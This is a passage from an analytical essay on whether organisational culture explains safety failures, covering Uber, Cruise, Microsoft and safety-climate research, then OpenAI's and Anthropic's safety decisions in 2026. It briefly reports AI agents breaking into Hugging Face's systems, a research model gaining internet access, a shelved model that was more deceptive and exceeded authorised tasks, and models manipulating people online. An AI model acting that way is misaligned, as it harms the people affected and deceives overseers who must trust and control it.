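The evidence against Uber is good but less direct. Its managers had caught 18 operators using phones, and they knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. They could easily have reduced these hazards by watching more of the recordings they already had, although neither fact showed that a death was likely within months.

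At Cruise, the Slack message and the notes from the next morning prove that staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators, but these records don't show whether anyone had foreseen that a car might drag a person.

Ignored warnings are also less damning if an organisation receives many misleading ones, like the complaints about Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh. Investigators who start from a disaster will naturally look for the warnings that came true. Judging whether managers were negligent also requires knowing how many equally serious warnings they received, how many of those were right, and what it would have taken to act on them all.

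Sometimes an organisation's own records would allow a fairer test. Uber's cameras recorded its operators on safe trips as well as on the one that ended in the Tempe crash. A reviewer could have counted how many operators were looking at their phones in a random sample of those recordings. If many were, the operator in Tempe was doing what had become normal at Uber, and the case for blaming its culture would be strong. That case would be much weaker if hardly any were.

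## How well does measured culture predict conduct, and can it be changed?

Uber could have measured its operators' habits directly by watching a sample of its own recordings. Most organisations have no such recordings, so researchers give staff a questionnaire and compare the answers with accidents or misconduct. They have done this in enough workplaces to say roughly how well the answers predict what people do. They have less evidence on whether an organisation can improve its culture on purpose.

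### Turning answers into a score

The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early questionnaire on safety climate in 1980. For a typical item in such surveys, employees rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard. Researchers average each person's answers, then average those scores across the team.

An average can hide disagreement. Suppose two teams of five answer that item:

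| | Answers | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Team B | 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers often measure agreement by dividing the team's variance by the variance expected from random answers, which is 2 on a five-point scale, and subtracting the result from 1. Team A scores 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Team B's score is negative, which researchers usually treat as zero. By a common rule of thumb, the average describes a shared climate only if the score is at least 0.7, so a study might drop team B. But the person in team B who answered 1 may be the only member who has ever reported a hazard.

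Questionnaires on ethics cover a wider range of things. One that Bart Victor and John Cullen developed in the 1980s measures whether people in an organisation base their decisions on self-interest, care for others or principles. They combined these three bases with three points of reference (the individual, the organisation and wider society) to get nine possible climates. Studies have consistently found five: a self-interested climate, a caring one, one based on personal morality, one based on company rules, and one based on the law or professional codes. These don't form a single scale from bad to good. If a tester skipped a check, colleagues in a caring climate might cover for him, while colleagues in a rule-based one might report him.

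Muel Kaptein's questionnaire on ethical culture contains 58 statements about eight conditions. The conditions include whether expectations are clear, whether managers set a good example, whether staff can discuss problems, and whether the organisation punishes breaches. Another, feasibility, is whether employees have the time and resources to behave well. A company could therefore raise its culture score by hiring more testers, though most people would call that a change in resources rather than culture.

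Ross and Arnold (2026), in *Rethinking Organizational Ethical Culture*, found this sort of confusion throughout the field. They analysed 155 articles, whose definitions of ethical culture contained 50 attributes, and reduced these to 22 themes. They also found measures that overlapped with measures of other things, and conclusions about groups that rested on data about individuals. Overlap is a serious problem for prediction because if a culture questionnaire includes questions about whether colleagues break the rules, its scores will naturally correlate with rule-breaking.

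The sociologist Ron Westrum took a different approach and sorted organisations by how they handle information:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Power | Rules | The mission |
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained to bring it |
| Response to failure | Find a scapegoat | Apply the rules | Investigate the cause |

The engineer who warned his client about flood insurance was in something like what Westrum calls a pathological organisation, at least on that project. Westrum's types are easy to turn into survey questions, and DORA's surveys of software teams have included questions about how colleagues treat failures and people who bring bad news.

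Maturity models apply a similar idea to responsible AI. Microsoft researchers published one in 2023, after interviews and focus groups with more than 90 practitioners. It describes 24 aspects of an organisation's work, such as leadership support and how teams measure risks, at five levels from "latent" to "leading". The levels reflect what practitioners consider good practice. The researchers did not follow products after release to see which harmed people, so the model can help a team find gaps, but it isn't evidence that a team at level 4 causes less harm than one at level 2.

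### What safety climate predicts

The most useful evidence comes from ordinary workplace accidents, which are common enough to count. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined studies of factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. The table gives some of their average correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and which they adjusted for the unreliability of questionnaires:

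| Predictor | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 | Too few studies |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Climate as each individual sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Climate as the group sees it | 0.51 | −0.39 |

Safety knowledge (a form of ability) and safety motivation (a form of inclination) both predicted safe behaviour slightly better than climate did. This fits the researchers' initial theory that climate affects behaviour by changing what people know and want.

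The group's climate was the best of these predictors of accidents. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.39 means that climate accounts for about 15% of the differences between groups in accidents. Without adjusting for unreliable measures, the correlation is −0.34 and the share is 12%. For individuals' own views of the climate, the share is only 2%.

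Even fifteen per cent would be useful to a safety inspector. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 63% of the groups with a worse climate than the median would also have more accidents than the median, compared with 37% of the groups with a better climate. An inspector who could visit only half the sites would find noticeably more of the dangerous ones by choosing those with poor scores than by choosing at random, but she would still miss many.

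The group score may predict accidents better than individual scores because it averages out people's moods, and because a careful worker can still be hurt by a careless colleague. But the group result comes from 13 studies of 421 groups, while the individual result comes from 27 studies of about 27,600 people.

Christian and colleagues counted both management's commitment to safety and the organisation's personnel practices among the parts of climate. Of all the parts, personnel practices had the strongest group-level correlation with accidents, at −0.46. The studies behind that figure recorded only whether an organisation had the practices, so the best predictor labelled "climate" was arguably a measure of structure, which complicates the case for culture. There were only three such studies, however, so the lead over the other parts could easily be chance.

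In most of these studies, the people who answered the survey were also the people who might get hurt. A miner has good reason to notice an unsafe tunnel, but an engineer whose model wrongly denies strangers a loan is not harmed by the error and may never find out about it. Climate might therefore predict harm to users less well than it predicts injuries to staff, and a technology company's staff could sincerely report an excellent climate while its customers were being harmed.

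### Misconduct, including misconduct out of loyalty

Researchers often divide the causes of unethical choices at work into "bad apples" (the person), "bad cases" (the issue) and "bad barrels" (the organisation). Three decades of studies have found predictors of all three kinds. Misconduct is generally less common in organisations with caring climates and more common in those with self-interested ones, although the strength of the link varies between countries.

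Misconduct also covers a wide range of acts. Kaptein's list of 37 kinds of unethical behaviour ranges from dealing with disreputable suppliers to violating human rights, so a company's total could fall because staff stopped doing the minor things. Disasters and serious crimes are too rare for most surveys to capture, so a good correlation with everyday misconduct doesn't show that a questionnaire's scores would predict another failure like Robodebt.

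Some newer research deals with wrongdoing meant to help the employer, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* combined 410 studies with 140,808 participants. Employees were more likely to behave this way if they felt drawn to their organisation or if it put them under stress. How strongly they identified with the organisation partly explained the link with attraction.

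Building a strong culture may therefore fail to improve conduct. Pride and loyalty would raise the score on many staff surveys, but they can also give people a reason to protect the company from its regulators. Cruise's staff saw regulators as opponents, and greater loyalty would probably not have made them more candid.

Managers' conduct seems to matter too. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* found a moderate link between exploitative, authoritarian or abusive leadership and employees' wrongdoing on the organisation's behalf. It drew on 12 studies with 6,892 participants in China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Iran and the United States.

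### Who answered, and what happened first

In many studies, the same people describe both the climate and their own conduct. *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior* (Morrow et al., 2009), for example, used a single survey of 421 railway maintenance workers to measure both. Someone who is in a good mood, or who wants to look good, may give generous answers throughout, which creates shared-source bias. If such influences account for a quarter of the variation in each set of answers, the two sets will correlate at 0.25 even if climate has no effect on behaviour.

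Christian and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing self-reported accidents with official records. If the bias explained their results, climate should have predicted self-reported accidents better, but it predicted recorded accidents better. Group climate had a correlation of −0.42 with recorded accidents and −0.21 with self-reported ones, although only two group-level studies used self-reports. For individuals' views of climate, the correlations were −0.20 and −0.13.

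This objection therefore seems to do little to weaken the accident results. It is a bigger problem for the behaviour results, because 30 of the 31 correlations between individuals' views of climate and their safe behaviour relied on self-reports. Official records also have faults. Where managers punish people for reporting injuries, many injuries may go unrecorded, which would make a bad climate look safer than it is.

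Accidents may also change the climate. After a colleague loses a finger, people may well conclude that managers don't care about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, by Beus and colleagues, points out that many studies compared climate with injuries that had happened before the survey. When Beus and colleagues separated the two directions, injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) examined climate among chemical workers both as a possible warning of future incidents and as a possible result of past ones.

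These studies also do not compare the effects of culture with those of technical design. Suppose a factory fits guards to its machines, injuries fall, and workers say in the next survey that managers care about their safety. A study that measures only safety climate and injuries would find them correlated, and the effect of the guards would be attributed to climate. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to record the condition of the machines as well as the workers' opinions, at many sites.

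The field's history helps explain the gap. Payne et al. describe how accident research first concentrated on engineering, human factors and careless individuals, and later turned to organisations. Each subject developed its own literature, and few studies compared them directly. Even a very accurate estimate of how strongly climate correlates with accidents therefore can't support the claim that culture matters more than design.

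Research on responsible AI relies mostly on interviews and is further from making such a comparison. Deng and colleagues call for more studies that follow organisations over time, which would at least help to show whether culture changes before products do.

### Experiments in changing a climate

An experiment can deal with both reverse causation and unmeasured differences in equipment. Zohar and Polachek ran one in 2014. They asked workers about their most recent conversation with their supervisor, and randomly chose some supervisors to receive two feedback sessions on how much they had brought safety into these conversations, while the others received no feedback.

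Safety climate and scores from independent safety audits improved in the first group but did not change in the second. The audits are the most important evidence, because workers might have changed their answers without changing what they did. Workers' own reports of safe behaviour improved in both groups, so those reports alone would have been poor evidence that the feedback worked. The follow-up came only eight weeks after the intervention, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted.

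Training the people who are supposed to speak up has been less successful in at least one careful trial. In 2016 Raemer and colleagues reported an experiment in which 71 practising anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation where colleagues made questionable decisions. Those randomly assigned to attend a workshop on speaking up beforehand challenged the decisions no more effectively than the rest.

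The two trials differed in too many ways to compare directly. But their results fit what engineers told Widder and colleagues, which was that the difficulty in raising concerns was often the person listening. A workshop that teaches someone what to say to a surgeon doesn't necessarily make the surgeon more willing to listen.

Survey scores can also change without a matching change in conduct. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) reports on manufacturing plants where staff completed a climate survey at the start of a safety programme and again a year later, while observers recorded how they worked. The size of the change in climate scores did not necessarily match the change in behaviour. A company that judges a culture programme by its staff survey may therefore wrongly conclude that the programme worked or failed.

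### Microsoft's security culture

Microsoft has made one of the largest recent attempts to change a technology company's culture. In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It did not automate the work or set up an alert for old keys. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed it to open government accounts too.

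The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion. In its 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. Like the inquiries into Uber and Cruise, this one started from a disaster. But the board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. The comparison makes the finding harder to dismiss as hindsight, although a missing control is an engineering fault as well as a sign of culture.

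Some of the board's evidence did not depend on the hack. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until the following March, although no technical obstacle prevented an earlier correction.

Microsoft had tried to change its culture before. In 2002 Bill Gates told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and the company interrupted work on Windows to train thousands of developers. The board concluded that Microsoft had since drifted away from this approach, which suggests that the company did change its priorities but the change did not last.

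It launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it the next May, when chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had done. The programme combined several kinds of change:

| Change | Kind | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing signing keys automatically | Engineering | Someone would have to remove the automation |
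| Deleting 5.75 million unused cloud accounts for organisations by September 2024 | Engineering | Staff could leave new ones unused |
| Putting a deputy security chief in each major division | Structure | A reorganisation |
| Including security in executives' bonuses and employees' reviews | Incentives | A new pay policy |
| Training staff and telling them to put security first | Culture, if it lasts | Commercial pressure |

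The first change addresses a cause of the 2023 intrusion, and would work even if Microsoft's engineers resented it. The second addresses a different weakness, which Russian hackers exploited in late 2023, weeks after the initiative began. They got into senior executives' email by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check on a user's identity.

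The financial incentives were modest for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards. For the following year, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on security.

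Microsoft's progress reports on the initiative contain much better evidence about engineering than about culture. In September 2024 the company said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers had been working on it. By April 2025 it described five of the initiative's 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on 11 more. It also said a single hardened system now checked 90% of the login tokens for its own applications. This addresses the sort of flaw that let the consumer key open government accounts.

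On culture, the company mostly reported how many people had completed its training. In November 2025 it added that engineers' sentiment about security had risen nine points since early 2024. An improved climate would produce that result, but so would engineers learning which answer their performance reviews reward. The company was also assessing itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had made the original assessment of the company's culture, could not check whether that culture had improved, because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

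In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. They compromised about 400 organisations, according to the security company Eye Security. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft had issued a fix in early July, but attackers found a way around it. The underlying code was older than the initiative, so the original flaws are weak evidence about the new culture. The incomplete fix is more relevant because engineers wrote it a year after Nadella's instruction, though a conscientious team can also fail to fix a difficult bug.

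That September a security researcher, Dirk-jan Mollema, described another flaw in how Microsoft checked login tokens, which could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's cloud accounts. To its credit, Microsoft had fixed the flaw within days of his report, and it found no sign that anyone had used it. However, an outsider had again found a serious weakness in the system at the centre of the 2023 intrusion.

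Breaches are a poor measure of cultural change because their number depends on the attackers' skill as well as Microsoft's, and Microsoft is an unusually attractive target. A better test is what employees do about risks outside the initiative's targets. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised them, but often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. According to ProPublica, people involved in the work had warned Microsoft about the risk. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the article, more than a year after telling every employee to put security first.

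## What do the leading AI companies show?

Satya Nadella had to tell Microsoft's staff to put security first, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have described safety as part of their purpose since they began. Both companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and employ many of the leading safety researchers. If they still take serious risks, it is hard to blame ignorance or a missing statement of values. Even these researchers lack some of the ability they need, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, but they are well placed to recognise this limit.

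At least four other things could explain how the companies behave, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Culture | Staff hold back work that no rule requires them to hold back, before anything goes wrong |
| Formal rules | The company acts when a model crosses a written threshold, even if its leaders would rather not |
| Outside pressure | The company acts after bad publicity, a new law or a customer's complaint |
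| Competition | The company keeps any restraint short and cheap, and drops promises that its rivals have not made |

One decision can show several of these signs. A company might pause because of a scandal, keep the pause short because of its rivals, and have staff who wanted to pause all along.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that OpenAI broke up the team and that Leike called for "cultural change".

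Leike also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the processing power that AI research needs. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Outsiders can't see how much a company's leaders care about safety, but anyone with the usage logs could check whether the team got its share. The reason for any shortfall wouldn't be in the logs. Leaders who cared a great deal about safety might still have given the compute to a product team because a rival was about to launch something better. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he may have had an interest in criticising OpenAI.

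Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about AI's risks. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, employees could no longer say things they once could, which is close to the definition of a change in culture. However, giving lobbyists a say over research papers is a change in structure, and it could have caused the silence by itself.

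The departures may have changed the culture further. Futurism reported that a researcher who left OpenAI later that year regretted "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". By October 2026, an employee of three and a half years could describe himself as one of the company's longest-serving. Most of his colleagues had therefore learned OpenAI's norms after he did, and many of them after Leike had left.

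### David Robinson's criticism

That employee was David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned and argued in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that the company's culture was "broken". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant.

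He mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

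Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. If each launch has a 5% chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches is about 46%. If OpenAI learned enough to halve the risk of each launch, the chance would still be about 26%. That might be acceptable if a failure means a chatbot insults someone, but not if it means a break-in at another company.

Iterative deployment is partly a strategy, which OpenAI defends openly and its staff can dispute. Robinson also criticises the optimistic assumption behind it, that the company will be able to fix problems. That assumption is closer to culture in Schein's sense. OpenAI may have released so many models without disaster that people forgot the approach was a gamble, much as the young company kept advertising because advertising kept working.

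Robinson's job gave him a good view of how much time each launch allowed for safety work. But he had decided to leave, and people who thought the pace was reasonable had less reason to write to The Atlantic. Outsiders could check his impression if they knew how long each of the 12 reports took and how many launches OpenAI postponed because of what a report contained.

His complaint is very similar to the one Leike made more than two years earlier. The company had grown and many of its safety staff had changed in the meantime, so a few individuals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either a lasting culture or lasting commercial pressure would explain the similarity.

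It is hard to tell how freely people at OpenAI can voice such doubts before they resign. Bot Mutiny also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch did not report any connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but the dismissals might still make colleagues more cautious. However, Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, publicly wrote in September that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, though a vice-president can probably say this more safely than a new recruit.

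### What OpenAI did

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Its conduct in the second half of 2026 supports this reply:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced new safeguards and a two-week pause in some training | Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested a coming model, Astra, might be very dangerous in hackers' hands |
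| 1 September | Gave Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical" | Further tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| By 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend |
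| 18 November | Described stricter controls, including a required review before staff can use a model and another before its release | The incidents above |

The same table supports Robinson's claim that OpenAI improves too late. Almost every step came after a failure or a worrying test result, as one would expect from a company that works by trial and error. Both this claim and OpenAI's claim that it keeps improving could be true.

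Formal rules best explain the response to Astra's rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical threshold, even during development. OpenAI wrote this rule before it had such a model.

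The rule still leaves much to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. The leaders can also rewrite the framework, and in August they were doing so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The more often leaders reject the group's advice, the more the outcome depends on their own priorities rather than the rule. OpenAI could show how often this happens by publishing the number of rejections.

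OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that people at the company will give something up for safety. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved it even though it had harmed no customers and competition gave the company a reason to release it.

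However, a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI might have shelved it to avoid angry customers or another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Shelving it also had a limited cost, because its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The case that culture explains the decision would be stronger if internal messages showed that the sales staff wanted to launch anyway and lost the argument. If OpenAI had written down the pass mark before it saw the results, that would strengthen the case for formal rules.

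The autumn pause followed a failure inside the company and lasted less than two weeks. This fits a different explanation, that people there took the failure seriously but worried about their rivals. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising this disadvantage, since it makes the pause look more principled. It would be useful to know whether training could resume only once the containment had passed a test, or whether managers had set a date in advance.

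The controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* depend less on how staff feel. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone still has to give that order. These are engineering changes, like Microsoft's automatic replacement of signing keys.

Legal requirements account for only some of OpenAI's practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, matches the company's procedures to California's and the European Union's requirements, and states that other internal practices go further than the law requires.

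By September the company had also moved closer to Robinson's view of good practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain advanced training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Both sides accept the nuclear industry as a model but disagree about how fast to go before AI companies can meet its standard.

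### Anthropic and its promise to pause

Anthropic should be a more favourable case for the idea that culture decides outcomes. Its founders left OpenAI and built a company around their concern for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a view similar to Seth's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", though he also includes the choices of the societies that govern it.

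In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for its safety procedures, whether or not rivals did the same. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Competition is the most natural explanation, because a company that promises to stop alone has more to lose when rivals are close behind. Anthropic might also have learned that its early thresholds were badly drawn, which is how OpenAI explains rewriting its own framework. The two explanations would lead to different replacements. A company worried about rivals would keep the promise on condition that they made it too, while one worried about bad thresholds would write better ones and still promise to stop alone.

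Anthropic told Axios in August that its commitment to safety had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A claim about the technology doesn't replace the promise, which was meant for a time when the safeguards might not be enough. But dropping the promise openly was better than decoupling, which would have meant leaving it on the company's website and ignoring it.

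The episode also shows that a voluntary rule can do little to restrain the people who wrote it. Anthropic could change the text if its culture was too weak to keep the promise, and if the culture was strong enough, writing the promise down added little.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. But he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

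Coxon's resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's culture had failed, and somewhat better evidence that employees expected competition to overwhelm it. He had worked there only four months, so he had seen few decisions. He left two months before he would have received any shares, which suggests that he was sincere, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Evidence from people who stayed is more persuasive in one respect, because admitting a problem was against their interests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. At many companies, a senior employee who said this about the main product would expect to be fired.

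Coxon described to Time magazine an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. In his account, people notice the danger and talk about it freely, which is usually a sign of a healthy safety culture, but the company carries on.

This makes competition and culture hard to separate. The race is real, but the belief that nobody can do anything about it is a shared assumption that could persist after the facts changed. Coxon thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. A researcher could test this by asking staff how far ahead or behind their rivals are, then comparing the answers with what the rivals later release. If staff consistently overestimated the threat, culture would be making the competition worse.

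Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, puts more weight on the market. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but its models had manipulated people on the internet, and Benton thinks the company's better record is "partly a matter of luck". Accidents are therefore an uncertain guide to which company has the better culture.

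### The November statement and the delay

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February.

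More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. Few of them can have seen how Anthropic makes decisions, so the number shows how many people distrust the company but is weak evidence about its culture. The organisers published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, when it would attract the most attention. But most of their evidence was the company's public conduct, which anyone can check without trusting the organisers.

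Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

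Of all these episodes, this one looks most like a result of the company's culture. The company held back before anything went wrong, apparently without an outside order, and set itself a higher standard. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving model capabilities to safety work. If that shift lasts, it would be the opposite of what Leike complained about at OpenAI.

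Outside pressure could also explain the delay. Coxon's resignation had made Anthropic a target, the November statement had just called it unsafe, and Amodei presented the delay as a demonstration of the laws he wanted Congress to pass. If Anthropic's managers agreed on the delay in October, the statement can't have caused it. If the standard had not been met by January, waiting longer would suggest that Anthropic cared mainly about safety, because a company that cared mainly about its reputation would be tempted to start.

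Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate, about 5–7% of six weeks, is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will have better methods when training starts than it would have had in November.

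The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. If Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over AI research, the waits would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The waits can add up because each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has so far adopted the measure only as an experiment.

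Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay may be a sacrifice for Anthropic, and so a good sign of what its leaders value, even if it barely changes when the world gets dangerous AI. Neither figure measures whether the delay achieved its stated purpose of making one model more secure and better behaved. Lifland's group also wants a much longer pause and an international agreement, so it has reason to stress how little one company can do alone. Its estimate also depends on an uncertain forecast.

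Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies its strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed. Sometimes the company makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. These forced decisions make it especially hard to infer the company's culture from its conduct, because they can look just like principled ones.

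Comparing the two companies can't show how much competition matters either, because both face it. Their staff also overlap, since Leike and Coxon each worked at both.

### Letting outsiders in

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Benton worries that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. In his essay, Amodei proposes that every leading AI company host embedded evaluators, independent specialists with roughly the access of an employee, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

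Such evaluators could find out when Anthropic decided on its delay, how often OpenAI's leaders reject their advisers' recommendations, and how much compute safety teams receive. They could also sit in meetings and notice which objections people raise and which they keep to themselves. This would be closer than a staff survey to how early researchers studied culture.

Employees may behave better in front of these observers, and a company that invited them voluntarily could ask them to leave. Their reports would be most useful if they could publish criticism without the company's permission.

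### Should safety-minded staff stay?

Employees who already have this access have to decide whether they can do more good by using it or by leaving. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged them to leave. Bengio helped to develop deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

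He concedes that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake in their decision, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI and is hiring. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that someone less conscientious would take the job. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped by this argument, because by staying they risk taking part in enormous harm. The argument assumes that a company's culture depends largely on who works there.

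Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a reckless launch. Twenty of those 40 leave, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one in five would object. It now has 24 objectors. If its leaders give way only when they fear losing many people at once, the fall from 40 to 24 could determine whether they stop the launch. If one good argument is enough to persuade them, 24 people can probably supply it. If the leaders feel bound to match their rivals whatever anyone says, the number of objectors makes no difference, and the 20 who left could be more useful elsewhere.

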